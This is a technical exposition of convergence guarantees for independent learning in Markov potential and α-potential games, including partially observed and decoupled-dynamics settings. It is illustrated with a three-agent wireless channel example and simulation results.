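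When collided packets stay in the buffer, the rewards still pass the test, but the game no longer has a Markov potential. The table gives the expected total rewards of agents 1 and 2 in a two-step game where all buffers start full and agent 3 always waits.

| | Agent 2 waits, then sends | Agent 2 sends twice |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 waits twice | 0 and 1 | 0 and 1.4 |
| Agent 1 sends, then waits | 1 and 1 | −0.2 and 0.8 |

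The test also applies to whole plans. The mixed difference is −1.2 for agent 1 but −0.6 for agent 2, because a collision guarantees that agent 2 has a packet to send at the second step. If collisions destroy packets, the last entry becomes −0.2 for agent 1 and 0.2 for agent 2, and both mixed differences are −1.2.

Giving the agents more information can also eliminate the potential function. Suppose collisions destroy packets, but agent 2 can see agent 1's buffer. Agent 2 chooses between never sending and sending at the second step if agent 1's buffer is full, and agent 1 has the same two plans as before. The differences are now 0 and −0.6, because agent 1's first transmission affects whether agent 2 sends later. Zhang, Ren and Li therefore restrict agents to policies based on their own local states when they prove a result of this kind.

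A game can have a stage potential in every state without being a Markov potential game. In an example from Leonardos and colleagues, agent A earns 2 in one state and agent B earns 2 in the other, whatever they do. Since the rewards in each state are constant, each stage game trivially has a potential. But the state changes exactly when the agents choose different actions, so the choice of next state is a game of matching pennies. The game has no equilibrium without randomization, so it can't be a Markov potential game.

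Zhang, Ren and Li use a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which the state shows whether both agents cooperated in the last round. Each agent gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both betray, while a lone betrayer gets 0 and the other gets −3. The one-shot game passes the test. Suppose that the discount factor is 0.9, the initial state indicates cooperation, and agent 2 cooperates as long as both did so in the last round. Then:

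1. Agent 1 switches from always betraying to agent 2's conditional rule and gains 8.
2. Agent 2 switches to cooperating unconditionally, which changes nothing.
3. Agent 1 goes back to always betraying and gains 10.
4. Agent 2 goes back to its conditional rule and gains 9.

The agents are back where they began, but their gains add up to 27 instead of zero.

Leonardos and colleagues show that a stage potential yields a Markov potential if actions do not affect the state. They also construct a Markov potential game in which the players' rewards are directly opposed in one state, but later rewards compensate for the conflict. A game can therefore fail the stage test and still have a Markov potential.

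### Why independent gradient steps climb the potential

Suppose that a game has a Markov potential and every agent sees the full state. The definition implies that $V_i(\pi)=\Phi(\pi)+U_i(\pi_{-i})$ for some function $U_i$ that does not involve agent $i$'s policy. Its gradient is therefore

$$\nabla_{\pi_i}V_i(\pi)=\nabla_{\pi_i}\Phi(\pi).$$

In independent policy gradient, each agent takes a small step along the gradient of its own value and then projects the result back onto valid probabilities:

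$$\pi_i^{t+1}=\mathrm{Proj}\big(\pi_i^t+\eta\nabla_{\pi_i}V_i(\pi^t)\big).$$

Together, these separate updates are one step of gradient ascent on $\Phi$, although no agent knows $\Phi$. If the step size $\eta$ is small enough, each step raises $\Phi$ by at least $\|\pi^{t+1}-\pi^t\|^2/(2\eta)$. Since $\Phi$ is bounded above, the steps must eventually become small, and the agents approach a stationary point.

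It remains to show that a stationary point is a Nash equilibrium. Let $d^\pi(s)$ be the expected discounted number of visits to state $s$. Let $\bar A_i(s,a_i)$ be agent $i$'s advantage, or what it would gain by playing $a_i$ once in state $s$ and otherwise keeping to its policy, averaged over the other agents' actions. If agent $i$ switches to $\pi_i'$ and $\pi'$ is the resulting joint policy, its gain is

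$$\begin{aligned}V_i(\pi')-V_i(\pi)&=\sum_sd^{\pi'}(s)\sum_{a_i}\pi_i'(a_i\mid s)\bar A_i(s,a_i)\\&\le\sum_sd^{\pi'}(s)\max_{a_i}\bar A_i(s,a_i)\\&\le M\sum_sd^{\pi}(s)\max_{a_i}\bar A_i(s,a_i),\end{aligned}$$

where $M=\max_sd^{\pi'}(s)/d^\pi(s)$. The last line works because the best advantage in a state is never negative. The sum in that line is the largest first-order gain that agent $i$ can find by changing its own policy. At a stationary point this gain is zero, so even a large change can't help. This property is called gradient domination, and it needs every state to have a positive chance of being visited.

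### What the convergence theorems guarantee

Leonardos and colleagues use this argument to derive a convergence rate. With exact gradients, at least one of the first $O(1/\epsilon^2)$ joint policies is an $\epsilon$-equilibrium. With gradients estimated from sampled episodes, the bound is $O(1/\epsilon^6)$ and holds in expectation. The constants are large. For three agents, eight states, two actions, a discount factor of 0.9 and $\epsilon=0.1$, the exact-gradient bound starts at about 7 billion steps. This number must then be multiplied by the size of the potential and by the square of a mismatch coefficient similar to $M$.

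*Independent Policy Gradient for Large-Scale Markov Potential Games* (Ding, Wei et al., 2022) removes the explicit dependence on the number of states from the exact-gradient bound. An ordinary gradient is small in states that the agents rarely visit, so learning there is slow. The paper's update drops the visit count and steps directly along the estimated values of the actions.

*Independent and Decentralized Learning in Markov Potential Games* (Maheshwari, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives a method that requires neither exact gradients nor separate episodes. Each agent updates its value estimates quickly and its policy slowly, so the other agents look almost stationary while it estimates its values. *High-Probability Nash Regret for Decentralized Learning in Markov α-Potential Games* (Etesami, 2026) proves a rate for agents that learn continuously from one cost observation per step. It also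 reports that in 2022 Fox and colleagues proved last-iterate convergence for natural policy gradient, which measures the size of a step by how much it changes the action probabilities.

The table compares the guarantees. In every case, the agents see the full state.

| Work | Feedback | Rate | What converges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leonardos and colleagues | Exact gradients | $O(1/\epsilon^2)$ steps | Best iterate |
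| Leonardos and colleagues | Sampled episodes | $O(1/\epsilon^6)$ | Best iterate, in expectation |
| Zhang, Ren and Li | Exact gradients | $O(1/\epsilon^2)$ steps | Random iterate, and the last iterate without a rate |
| Zhang, Ren and Li | Own actions and rewards | $O(1/\epsilon^6)$ samples, up to logarithms | Random iterate, with high probability |
| Ding and colleagues | Exact gradients | $O(1/\epsilon^2)$ steps | Random iterate |
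| Ding and colleagues | Samples, with linear function approximation | $O(1/\epsilon^5)$ samples | Random iterate |
| Fox and colleagues | Exact values | None | Last iterate |
| Maheshwari and colleagues | Own actions and rewards | None | Last iterate approaches the set of equilibria with probability 1 |
| Etesami | Own actions and costs, one sample per step | Average gap of $T^{-2/15}$, up to logarithms, plus fixed errors | Random iterate, with high probability |

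At a rate of $T^{-2/15}$, halving the shrinking part of the bound takes about 180 times as many steps. The errors that don't shrink with more steps include one that is larger when a single agent's action can change the distribution of the next state more. In the channel example, a full buffer stays full with probability 1 if the agent waits and 0.4 if it sends, so this error would be substantial.

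Faster rates need further conditions. Etesami reports that Sun and colleagues reached $O(1/\epsilon)$ steps by assuming a clear gap between the best action and the rest. He also credits Cheng and colleagues with an $O(1/\epsilon^2)$ bound for long-run average rewards.

None of these theorems applies directly to the channel example. Its agents see only their own sensors, and if they could see every buffer, the game would no longer have a potential function.

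### Games that nearly have a potential

A Markov α-potential game relaxes the definition by allowing an error of at most $\alpha$:

$$\big|\big(V_i(\pi')-V_i(\pi)\big)-\big(\Phi(\pi')-\Phi(\pi)\big)\big|\le\alpha$$

whenever $\pi'$ and $\pi$ differ only in agent $i$'s policy. Guo, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Markov α-Potential Games*, prove that every finite Markov game satisfies this for some $\alpha$. The question is therefore whether $\alpha$ is small enough to be useful. A joint policy that maximizes $\Phi$ is an $\alpha$-equilibrium, because no deviation can raise $\Phi$ and so none can gain more than $\alpha$.

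The mixed differences give a lower bound on $\alpha$. In the all-or-nothing channel with full buffers, when agent 3 sends, agents 1 and 2 can make four moves around a loop whose gains add up to 1 or −1. The changes in any potential function around the loop add up to 0, so at least one of them must differ from the corresponding gain by ¼ or more. A suitable function has an error of exactly ¼ everywhere, and its maximum has agents 1 and 3 sending, which happens to be an exact equilibrium. In the two-step game with retransmission, the same argument shows that $\alpha$ is at least 0.15.

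Guo and colleagues also show that if each agent's reward differs from a shared team reward by at most $\kappa$, then $\alpha\le2\kappa/(1-\gamma)^2$. With $\kappa=0.1$ and $\gamma=0.9$, this bound is 20, which is useless if rewards lie between 0 and 1, because no agent can then gain more than 10 by deviating. The true $\alpha$ can be much smaller, and they estimate it with a linear program that has infinitely many constraints. For congestion games in which a single agent has little influence on the shared state, their bound on $\alpha$ shrinks as the number of agents grows.

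Gradient learners face a larger error than the maximizer of $\Phi$ does. Guo and colleagues bound the average Nash gap by an expression of the form

$$K\sqrt{\frac{C}{T}+n^2\alpha},$$

where $n$ is the number of agents, $C$ is the range of the potential and $K$ includes a factor of $(1-\gamma)^{-3}$. The first term under the root vanishes with time, but the second does not. A learning step raises $\Phi$ by an amount roughly proportional to the square of the remaining gap, while the mismatch can cancel up to $n^2\alpha$ of that rise. Once the gap is about $n\sqrt\alpha$, up to constants, the proof can't guarantee further progress. Making $\alpha$ a hundred times smaller therefore lowers this floor only tenfold.

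Etesami's 2026 results improve on this when $\Phi$ is the discounted value of some stage function. The mismatch then adds $\alpha$ to the bound, with no multiplying factor. He applies the result to jobs competing for machines whose conditions change over time. In that setting, $\alpha$ is smaller when the number of jobs using a machine has less effect on its condition.

Other work covers more kinds of games. *An α-potential game framework for N-player dynamic games* (2024) includes games in continuous time, where the asymmetry between second derivatives of the agents' values replaces the mixed differences. Etesami also cites 2024 work by Das and Eksin on agents that must satisfy shared constraints.

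### Cycles and poor equilibria

Some learning rules fail to converge even when the game has an exact potential. Suppose the buffers in the channel example are always full and all three agents start by waiting. If each agent plays its best reply to the previous round, all three send, because a lone sender would earn 1. They collide, so each agent's best reply is now to wait, and all three wait in the next round. This cycle repeats forever, with the potential alternating between 0 and 0.6.

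The potential predicts each agent's gain only if the others stay put. If the agents take turns, every change raises the potential, and they soon reach an equilibrium. Small simultaneous steps also work. Let $p_i$ be the probability that agent $i$ sends. The gradients are

$$1-1.2p_2\ \text{ for agents 1 and 3},\qquad 1-1.2(p_1+p_3)\ \text{ for agent 2}.$$

With a step size of 5 or more, gradient learners that start from silence repeat the best-response cycle exactly. A step size of 0.59 or less guarantees that the potential never falls.

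The step sizes that general theorems guarantee to be safe can be much smaller than necessary. In an experiment by Leonardos and colleagues, eight agents chose among four facilities. The step size from their theorem was about $10^{-8}$, but learners with a step size of $10^{-4}$ reached an equilibrium in every run. At $10^{-3}$, they no longer converged consistently.

Even when learners converge, they may reach a poor equilibrium. With full buffers, the total reward is 2 in the equilibrium where agents 1 and 3 send, but 1 in the equilibrium where only agent 2 sends. If the agents take turns, whoever moves first determines which equilibrium they reach. Gradient learners with small steps reach the better equilibrium if every agent starts by sending half the time, and the worse one if agent 2 starts at 90% and the others at 10%.

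There are also equilibria with a total reward of zero, in which agent 2 sends with probability 5/6 and the other two probabilities add up to 5/6. Small disturbances push gradient learners away from these equilibria. Zhang, Ren and Li prove that the same holds generally for equilibria in which every agent uses every action in every state, because these are saddle points of the potential. An equilibrium in which any deviation strictly hurts the deviating agent is a local maximum, so it attracts nearby learners whether or not it is good for the group. One of their experiments used a game in which two agents earned a shared reward by joining the same network, and it had 13 such equilibria with different total rewards.

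### What partial observation breaks

A game can still have a potential when agents receive only local signals. The channel example with lost packets has one for any policies that use only local information. Each agent's gradient is still that agent's component of the gradient of $\Phi$, so small steps lead towards stationary points. *Learning to Cooperate via Policy Search* (Peshkin, Kim and colleagues, 2000) used this idea for agents that share a reward. With local signals, however, a stationary point may not be a Nash equilibrium, even if deviating agents can use only memoryless policies.

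Suppose that agent $i$ chooses its action from its latest signal. Its gain from switching to $\pi_i'$ is

$$\sum_{o_i}\sum_{a_i}\pi_i'(a_i\mid o_i)\sum_sd^{\pi'}(s)\,O_i(o_i\mid s)\,\bar A_i(s,a_i),$$

whereas the largest first-order gain is

$$\sum_{o_i}\max_{a_i}\sum_sd^{\pi}(s)\,O_i(o_i\mid s)\,\bar A_i(s,a_i).$$

With full observation, each state has its own term, so replacing $d^{\pi'}$ with $d^\pi$ only rescales that term. When states are aliased, the agent must act the same way in all of them, so their terms are summed. Replacing the visit counts then changes the weights inside the sum, and an action that looks bad under one set of weights may be good under the other.

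An example with a single radio is enough to show this. The radio sends each message in two parts. The reward is 1 if both parts use frequency A, 2 if both use frequency B, and 0 if they use different frequencies. In 80% of episodes the radio starts a new message. In 10% it takes over a message whose first part was already sent on A, and in the other 10% it takes over one whose first part was sent on B. It receives the same observation in all three situations.

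Suppose the radio always uses A, for an expected reward of 0.9. Always using B would earn 1.8. The table shows what the radio would gain by using B once, and how often each situation occurs under the two policies.

| First part | Gain from using B once | Visits if always A | Visits if always B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not yet sent | −1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Sent on A | −1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Sent on B | 2 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

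The gains add up to −1.5 when weighted by the current visits, so a small shift towards B lowers the reward and the radio stays with A. But they add up to 0.9 when weighted by the visits under the new policy, and this is the exact gain from switching completely to B. Always using A is therefore a stationary point but not an equilibrium.

If the radio could observe the situation, it would start using B to finish messages that had begun on B. That would make B the better choice for new messages too. Here $M$ is 9, and the gradient-domination bound is 9 × 0.1 × 2 = 1.8, which is above the true gain of 0.9. When the radio gets the same signal in all three situations, the first-order gain is zero, so the same bound would wrongly imply that the radio can't improve.

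Remembering the full history would remove the aliasing, but it would make $M$ enormous. Even if an agent chooses between two actions with equal probability, a deterministic policy can make a particular 20-step history 524,288 times as likely as it is under random choice. If the agent never tries some action, $M$ can be infinite. Jordan and Kamgarpour instead use short windows of recent history. The resulting game nearly has a potential function when states evolve independently and old observations soon stop mattering.

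## Agents whose states evolve independently

When agents see only noisy local signals, gradient learning can stop at a point that is not an equilibrium. Two 2026 papers prove stronger results for games with decoupled dynamics, in which each agent's state depends only on its own previous state and action. Jordan and Kamgarpour allow noisy signals but require a potential function. Etesami's October paper requires no potential function but assumes that each agent sees its own state exactly.

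### One decision problem per agent

Suppose that the agents start in independent states, have independent sensors and randomize independently. If an agent's policy ignores its rewards, nothing it sees or does then carries any information about the other agents. The probability of a joint state and action at step $h$ is a product,

$$\Pr(s_h=s,\,a_h=a)=\prod_j d_{j,h}(s_j,a_j),$$

where $d_{j,h}(s_j,a_j)$ is the probability that agent $j$ is in state $s_j$ and plays $a_j$ at that step. Only agent $j$'s own policy affects this factor. Agent $i$ can therefore replace everyone else by their average effect on its reward:

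$$\bar r_{i,h}(s_i,a_i)=\sum_{s_{-i},a_{-i}}r_i(s,a)\prod_{j\ne i}d_{j,h}(s_j,a_j).$$

In the channel example with lost packets, this average is $1-1.2q$, agent 1's expected reward for sending a packet when agent 2 sends with probability $q$. Agent 1 can estimate this average from its own rewards without knowing agent 2's policy, so it faces a single-agent problem while the other agents keep their policies fixed.

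Household batteries are another example. In Etesami's version, a household's stored energy depends on its own consumption and its own solar or wind power, while the price of grid electricity depends on everyone's demand. The model fits if the households are far enough apart. Neighbours share the same weather, so their stored energy would be correlated and the product formula would fail.

### A game played on short windows

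Jordan and Kamgarpour replace each agent's history with a window of $m$ observations and define a surrogate game whose states are these windows. Predicting rewards and signals in the surrogate game requires a belief about the hidden state. They compute this belief by starting from the game's initial distribution at the beginning of the window, as if the game had just begun, and applying Bayes' rule from there.

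Suppose agent 1, with $m=2$, reads "full", waits, reads "full" again, waits and reads "empty". Its exact belief that the buffer is full is then 0.963. If the first reading had been "empty", the exact belief would be 0.599. Both histories end in the same window, so the surrogate assigns 0.635 in both cases.

The surrogate is useful if such errors are small. Suppose that the exact and surrogate beliefs never differ by more than $(1-\rho)^{m-1}$ in total variation, which is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. The expected reward at each step is then off by at most twice that amount. The forecast of the next signal is off by a similar amount, and a wrong forecast can misjudge up to $H$ of future reward. Adding these errors over $H$ steps gives

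$$\epsilon_m=4H^2(1-\rho)^{m-1}.$$

This bounds the difference between a window policy's values in the two games. It also bounds the difference between the best replies' values, even if the deviating agent in the real game uses its full history. An $\epsilon$-Nash equilibrium of the surrogate is therefore an $(\epsilon+2\epsilon_m)$-Nash equilibrium of the real game. This step doesn't require decoupled dynamics.

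The learning result relies on decoupled dynamics and a suitable stage potential, which together give the real game an exact potential for policies that use only local information. Replacing the real game with the surrogate changes each value by at most $\epsilon_m$, so the surrogate has a potential function with an error of at most $2\epsilon_m$.

The required window length depends heavily on $\rho$. In a ten-step game, keeping the error $\epsilon_m$ at or below 0.1 requires $m=7$ if $\rho=0.8$, but $m=80$ if $\rho=0.1$. A window of ten already covers all the observations in the game, so when $\rho=0.1$ the bound doesn't justify discarding any of them.

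### How quickly beliefs must forget

The belief bound comes from an assumption called filter stability. Under this assumption, there is some $\rho>0$ such that whenever two histories of the same length continue with the same action and signal, the total variation distance between their beliefs shrinks to at most $1-\rho$ times its previous size. A window contains $m-1$ such continuations, which explains the exponent in the bound.

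For a buffer with two states, the worst-case factor is the share of the distance between two beliefs that remains after the transition, multiplied by the ratio between the signal's probabilities in the two states. Waiting turns a belief $b$ that the buffer is full into $0.4+0.6b$, so 60% of the distance remains. The ratio enters because Bayes' rule can multiply a small distance by up to that amount.

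| Action and sensor | Survives the transition | Largest stretch from the signal | Worst-case factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait, sensor right 60% of the time | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| Wait, sensor right 90% of the time | 0.6 | 9 | 5.4 |
| Transmit, either sensor | 0 | Irrelevant | 0 |

The channel example, with its 90% accurate sensor, does not satisfy the condition. A 60% accurate sensor does, with $\rho=0.1$, the value that required an 80-observation window. In this example, the condition holds only if the sensor is correct less than 62.5% of the time.

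A better sensor doesn't make an agent's memory more important. It only seems to because the condition covers every signal, including very unlikely ones. In the example with two histories, the beliefs before the last wait were 0.993 and 0.885, which are 0.11 apart. The "empty" reading moved both away from certainty, but one much further than the other, so the distance grew to 0.36. A "full" reading would have cut it to 0.008. Since "empty" has a probability of only 10% or 16%, depending on the history, the average distance falls to about 0.05 or 0.06.

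A sensor that is right 99% of the time would have a worst-case factor of 59, even though an agent with that sensor could ignore its past and still know the state of its buffer 99% of the time. Jordan and Kamgarpour say that filter stability requires both sufficiently noisy observations and dynamics that mix well.

An agent could satisfy the condition by adding noise to its own readings. If a reading is correct 90% of the time, replacing it with a coin flip three quarters of the time lowers its accuracy to 60%. But the theorem would then apply to a game with worse signals, and an agent might gain by going back to its original readings.

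### The algorithm

The learning method adapts one that Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Markov Games with Decoupled Dynamics*, designed for agents that see their own states. All agents start with uniformly random policies and run the following loop $K$ times:

1. **Collect data.** Every agent keeps its policy fixed for $T$ episodes. At each step, it picks a uniformly random action with probability $\zeta$ and otherwise follows its policy.
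2. **Estimate transitions.** For each step, window and action, the agent counts which window came next.
3. **Estimate rewards.** It averages the rewards it received after each combination of step, window and action. This average already includes the other agents' typical behaviour.
4. **Compute action values.** Starting from the last step and working backwards, it adds the estimated reward to the expected value of the next window under its current policy. The result $\hat Q_{i,h}(w_i,a_i)$ estimates the future reward from playing $a_i$ in window $w_i$.
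5. **Shift the policy.** It takes a small step from its current policy towards the greedy policy $G_{i,h}^k$, which always plays the action with the highest estimate:

$$\pi_{i,h}^{k+1}=\pi_{i,h}^{k}+\eta_k\big(G_{i,h}^k-\pi_{i,h}^{k}\big).$$

If $\eta_k$ were 1, every agent would switch completely to its best action at the same time. This can cause the endless cycle in which all three channel agents send together and then wait together. The theorem uses step sizes proportional to $1/\sqrt{n^2H^3k}$, where $n$ is the number of agents. With three agents, a horizon of $H=10$ and the constant from the proof, the first update moves about half a percent of the probability.

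The agents exchange no messages, but they have to agree in advance on the algorithm and on when to update, because the data in step 1 are reliable only if the other agents' policies also stay fixed.

### What the theorem assumes

Besides decoupled dynamics and independent sensors, the theorem has four assumptions.

- **Stage potential.** The rewards at every step have a potential that also covers changes in an agent's own state, as in the channel example.
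- **Filter stability.** The channel example fails with its 90% sensor and passes with a 60% one.
- **Signals that are always possible.** Every signal has a probability of at least $\beta>0$ in every state. In the channel example, $\beta$ is 0.1 with the 90% sensor and 0.4 with the 60% one. A perfect sensor fails, although agents can add noise to their own readings.
- **Concentrability.** The policies that the algorithm produces must not visit windows much less often than best replies would.

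The last assumption is the hardest to check. For iteration $k$, let $\kappa_k$ be the largest ratio, over all agents, steps and windows, of how often an agent's best reply would reach a window to how often its next policy does. A weighted harmonic mean of the $\kappa_k$ must stay below a constant $\kappa$. Since each $\kappa_k$ depends on the policies that learning produces, nobody can compute these values before the run.

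The ratios can be large from the start. With two actions, a nearly uniform policy produces a given sequence of six actions with probability about 1/64, while a deterministic best reply may produce it every time. For windows of seven observations, $\kappa_1$ can therefore be about 64. The ratio can be far larger if an agent almost abandons an action and its best reply later uses that action again. Jordan and Kamgarpour say that $\kappa$ doesn't depend on $m$, but their definition doesn't ensure this. They list finding games with a small $\kappa$ as an open problem.

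Zhang and colleagues had made a stronger assumption, that every policy visits every local state at every step with at least some fixed probability. With windows as states, this lower bound would shrink exponentially in $m$.

### One good policy among many

Under these assumptions, with high probability, at least one of the joint policies $\pi^1,\dots,\pi^K$ is an $\epsilon$-Nash equilibrium of the real game, even against deviations that use an agent's full history of signals and actions. The theorem doesn't say that the last policy is one. The proof shows why. Write $\Psi$ for the surrogate's approximate potential, $g_i^k$ for agent $i$'s possible gain from another window policy at iteration $k$, and $\epsilon_Q$ for the error in the action values. Each update satisfies

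$$\Psi(\pi^{k+1})-\Psi(\pi^k)\ \ge\ \frac{\eta_k}{\kappa_k}\sum_i g_i^k-2\eta_k nH\epsilon_Q-4n^2H^3\eta_k^2-4nH\epsilon_m.$$

If the possible gains are large, the potential rises. The last three terms subtract the effects of estimation error, simultaneous moves and short windows. Since the potential can't exceed $nH$, the gains can't stay large forever, but they can become small and then grow again.

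If every $\kappa_k$ were below $\kappa$, the same inequality would bound the weighted average of the gains. The agents could then use a shared seed to pick an iteration at random, with probability proportional to $\eta_k$, and the expected gap would be small. The weaker assumption on the mean guarantees only that a good iteration exists.

The window error enters every update at full size, while the progress shrinks with $\eta_k$. The error's contribution to the final bound therefore grows like $\sqrt K$, so longer runs require longer windows.

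The amount of data is the main obstacle to using the theorem. Let $A$ and $O$ be the largest numbers of actions and signals that any agent has. Up to constants and a factor for the confidence level, the number of episodes per iteration must be at least

$$\kappa^2n^2O^2H^6\cdot\frac{A^{2m+2}}{\beta^{2m}\epsilon^{2m+2}}.$$

With two actions, $m=7$, $\beta=0.4$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, the fraction alone is about $2\times10^{26}$, because the proof relies on data from every window. The exploration probability $\zeta$ equals $\epsilon$ in the theorem, so the proof guarantees only that a particular window of seven observations has probability at least $(0.4\times0.1/2)^7$, or about one in a trillion. Three agents in a ten-step game also need over 3 billion iterations, even if $\kappa=1$.

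For the channel example with a 60% sensor, the window has to cover all ten steps, and the fraction rises to about $4\times10^{36}$. However, the bound grows only quasi-polynomially with the number of agents, not exponentially, but only if $\kappa$ is also well behaved. Quasi-polynomial growth means that the exponent grows slowly, like a logarithm.

Jordan and Kamgarpour write that, to their knowledge, this is the first provable independent learning result for partially observable Markov games, although earlier proofs cover zero-sum games with a tree structure.

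### What happened in simulations

The algorithm worked with far less data in the two games that Jordan and Kamgarpour simulated. The first is their two-user channel, played for six steps with sensors that are each right 55% of the time. The worst-case belief factor is $1.222\times0.815\approx0.996$, so filter stability holds with $\rho\approx0.004$. The resulting error bound $\epsilon_m$ is above 140 for every window length, even though no user can earn more than 6 in an episode.

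The experiment used 500 iterations of 100,000 episodes each, with $\zeta=0.02$, and eight runs for each window length. The game is small enough to compute exact Nash gaps against full-history deviations. For every window length, the gap fell by a factor of 10 to 100 within about 20 iterations and then levelled off. Longer windows levelled off at smaller gaps, except that the curves for $m=5$ and $m=6$ coincided. For comparison, the fraction in the theorem would be about $10^{32}$ at $m=6$ and $\epsilon=0.02$.

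In the second game, two robots cross a 3×3 grid with two walls to reach the same goal within ten steps. Both must pass through the centre cell, and both lose reward when they share a cell. A robot's sensor reports its true cell half the time and a random cell otherwise. Filter stability fails because a robot that reaches the goal stays there. If one belief assigns probability 1 to the robot being at the goal and another assigns less, sensor readings of cells far from the goal move the second belief further from the first, which doesn't change.

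| Window | Total reward of both robots after training |
|---|---|
| 1 observation | About −19 |
| 2 observations | About 5.15 |
| 3 observations | About 5.32 |

The robots failed to reach the goal with one observation, but with two they reached it and avoided congestion. These numbers are rewards and don't measure how close the robots were to equilibrium. Computing an exact best reply would have required going through about $3\times10^{15}$ histories.

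Both experiments suggest that short windows can work where the theory gives no useful bound. Each used two agents and parameters chosen by hand after trial runs.

### Counting how agents spend their time

Etesami uses a different approach for agents that see their own states but don't know their own transition probabilities. Play continues forever, and each agent tries to maximize its long-run average reward.

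We can describe an agent by how it spends its time instead of by its policy. The occupancy measure $\rho_i(s_i,a_i)$ is the long-run share of steps that agent $i$ spends in state $s_i$ playing $a_i$. Dividing it by the total share of steps spent in $s_i$ recovers the policy. For example, if an agent's buffer is full in half of all steps, and the agent sends from a full buffer in a quarter of all steps, it sends with probability ½ when its buffer is full.

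Because the agents' states evolve independently, the long-run rewards become

$$V_i(\rho)=\sum_{s,a}r_i(s,a)\prod_j\rho_j(s_j,a_j).$$

Agent $i$'s expected payoff is linear in its own occupancy measure. The possible occupancy measures form a convex set, described by linear equations that require the entries to sum to 1 and the agent to enter each state as often as it leaves it. The stochastic game therefore reduces to a one-shot game in which each agent picks a point from its own convex set.

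The channel example becomes very simple in this form. Suppose that collisions destroy packets and each agent sees its own buffer. Let $u_i$ be the number of packets that agent $i$ sends per step. An empty buffer fills with probability 0.4, and sending a packet leaves the buffer empty with probability 0.6, so the buffer must be empty $1.5u_i$ of the time. The agent waits with a full buffer for the remaining $1-2.5u_i$. It can choose any $u_i$ from 0 to 0.4, and the rewards are

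$$V_1=u_1(1-1.2u_2),\qquad V_2=u_2\big(1-1.2(u_1+u_3)\big),\qquad V_3=u_3(1-1.2u_2).$$

The rewards are linear in the occupancy measures but not in the policies, so averaging two policies doesn't average their rewards. For example, an agent that always sends when its buffer is full sends 0.4 packets per step, but one that sends half the time when its buffer is full sends 0.29, which is more than half of 0.4.

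*Learning Stationary Nash Equilibrium Policies in n-Player Stochastic Games with Independent Chains* (Etesami, 2022) develops this approach for agents that know their own transition probabilities. It also shows that finding a Nash equilibrium is still PPAD-hard when states evolve independently, because the game is an ordinary one-shot game if every agent has only one state.

His agents kept their policies fixed until every agent had visited all of its own states, which required a signal or a batch length agreed in advance. *Scalable and Independent Learning of Nash Equilibrium Policies in n-Player Stochastic Games*, which he then wrote with Qin, removed the need to know the transition probabilities but still required the signal.

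### Learning from one continuing run

The October 2026 algorithm updates after every step, without episodes or signals. Since the agent doesn't know its transition probabilities, it works with a larger occupancy measure $q_i(s_i,a_i,s_i')$ that also records the next state. At each step, the agent does the following:

1. It derives a policy from its current $q_i^t$, plays an action and observes its reward and next state.
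2. It estimates the value of each state and action. The pair it has just visited gets the reward divided by that pair's current share of time, and all other pairs get zero. If an agent sends a packet in a quarter of all steps and earns 1 for one of them, the estimate for sending is 4. Most of the time it is zero, so it is about right on average.
3. It counts the transition. When the number of visits to a pair reaches 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, the agent narrows the range of transition probabilities that it considers plausible.
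4. It takes a mirror-descent step, which balances a higher estimated reward against staying close to the current occupancy measure:

$$q_i^{t+1}=\arg\max_{q_i}\Big\{\eta_t\langle q_i,\hat R_i^t\rangle-\tfrac12\|q_i-q_i^t\|^2\Big\}.$$

Here $\hat R_i^t$ is the estimate from step 2. The maximum is over all occupancy measures that are consistent with some plausible transition probabilities and assign every pair at least a fraction $\delta_i$ of the time. With this squared distance, the update is a gradient step followed by a projection onto the allowed set.

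The minimum share keeps the agent exploring and stops the estimates from becoming too large. But with a minimum of 0.05, a channel agent must sometimes wait with a full buffer, so it can send at most 0.38 packets per step instead of 0.4.

Etesami's $T^{-1/2}$ regret bound holds for arbitrary rewards. It implies an approximate CCE, to which the minimum shares add a small error. The bound depends on the size of each agent's own state space, not on the number of joint states, so having twenty buffers does not multiply it by a million.

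The proof requires every local chain to mix quickly and to keep visiting all its states under any stationary policy. The channel example violates this, because an agent that always waits never sees an empty buffer again once the buffer is full. If a waiting packet instead expires with probability 0.05 at each step, a full buffer empties after 20 steps on average even when the agent always waits. With a minimum share of 0.05, the theorem then starts to apply after about $10^{14}$ steps, which is over 3,000 years at a thousand steps per second. As with the other theorem, this is a worst-case guarantee, and a real run may settle much sooner.

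### When the policies themselves settle

Etesami's last-iterate result also requires variational stability. Let $g_i(q_{-i})$ list the average reward that each state and action would bring agent $i$, given the others' occupancy measures. The game must have a unique equilibrium $q^*$ with

$$\sum_i\langle g_i(q_{-i}),\,q_i^*-q_i\rangle\ \ge\ 0\quad\text{for all feasible } q,$$

and the sum may be zero only at $q^*$ itself. Each term is what agent $i$ would gain by switching to its equilibrium behaviour while the others stay put. The gains don't all have to be positive, but their sum does.

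In the channel example, the condition becomes

$$\sum_i\Big(1-1.2\sum_{j\sim i}u_j\Big)(0.4-u_i)\ \ge\ 0.$$

No agent can send more than 0.4 packets per step, so the first bracket is always at least 0.04. The sum is therefore positive unless every agent sends as much as possible, and the condition holds. The equilibrium is not strictly unique, because an agent's action has no effect when its buffer is empty, and different choices there count as different equilibria. Giving the agent only one action when its buffer is empty restores uniqueness.

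A small change to the game breaks the condition. If buffers refill with probability 0.5 instead of 0.4, the only equilibrium has agents 1 and 3 sending as much as possible and agent 2 sending nothing. Suppose agent 2 is sending 0.5 packets per step and the others none. Agents 1 and 3 would each gain 0.2 by moving to equilibrium, but agent 2 would lose 0.5, so the sum is −0.1.

Idealized gradient learners would still converge in this game. The two end agents always do better by sending, and once they send enough, agent 2 does better by stopping. So variational stability is sufficient for convergence but not necessary. The condition also fails in matching pennies, because the sum is zero everywhere, and there learners can cycle forever.

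Under variational stability, the proof tracks the squared distance between the current occupancy measures and $q^*$. Each step reduces this distance by an amount proportional to the sum above, apart from errors whose total is finite. With step sizes proportional to $t^{-a}$, where $1/2 < a \le 1$, the policies converge with high probability to a Nash equilibrium that is only approximate because of the minimum shares. The regret bound uses a constant step size of $T^{-1/2}$ or steps that shrink like $t^{-1/2}$, so the paper doesn't prove both guarantees for the same schedule.

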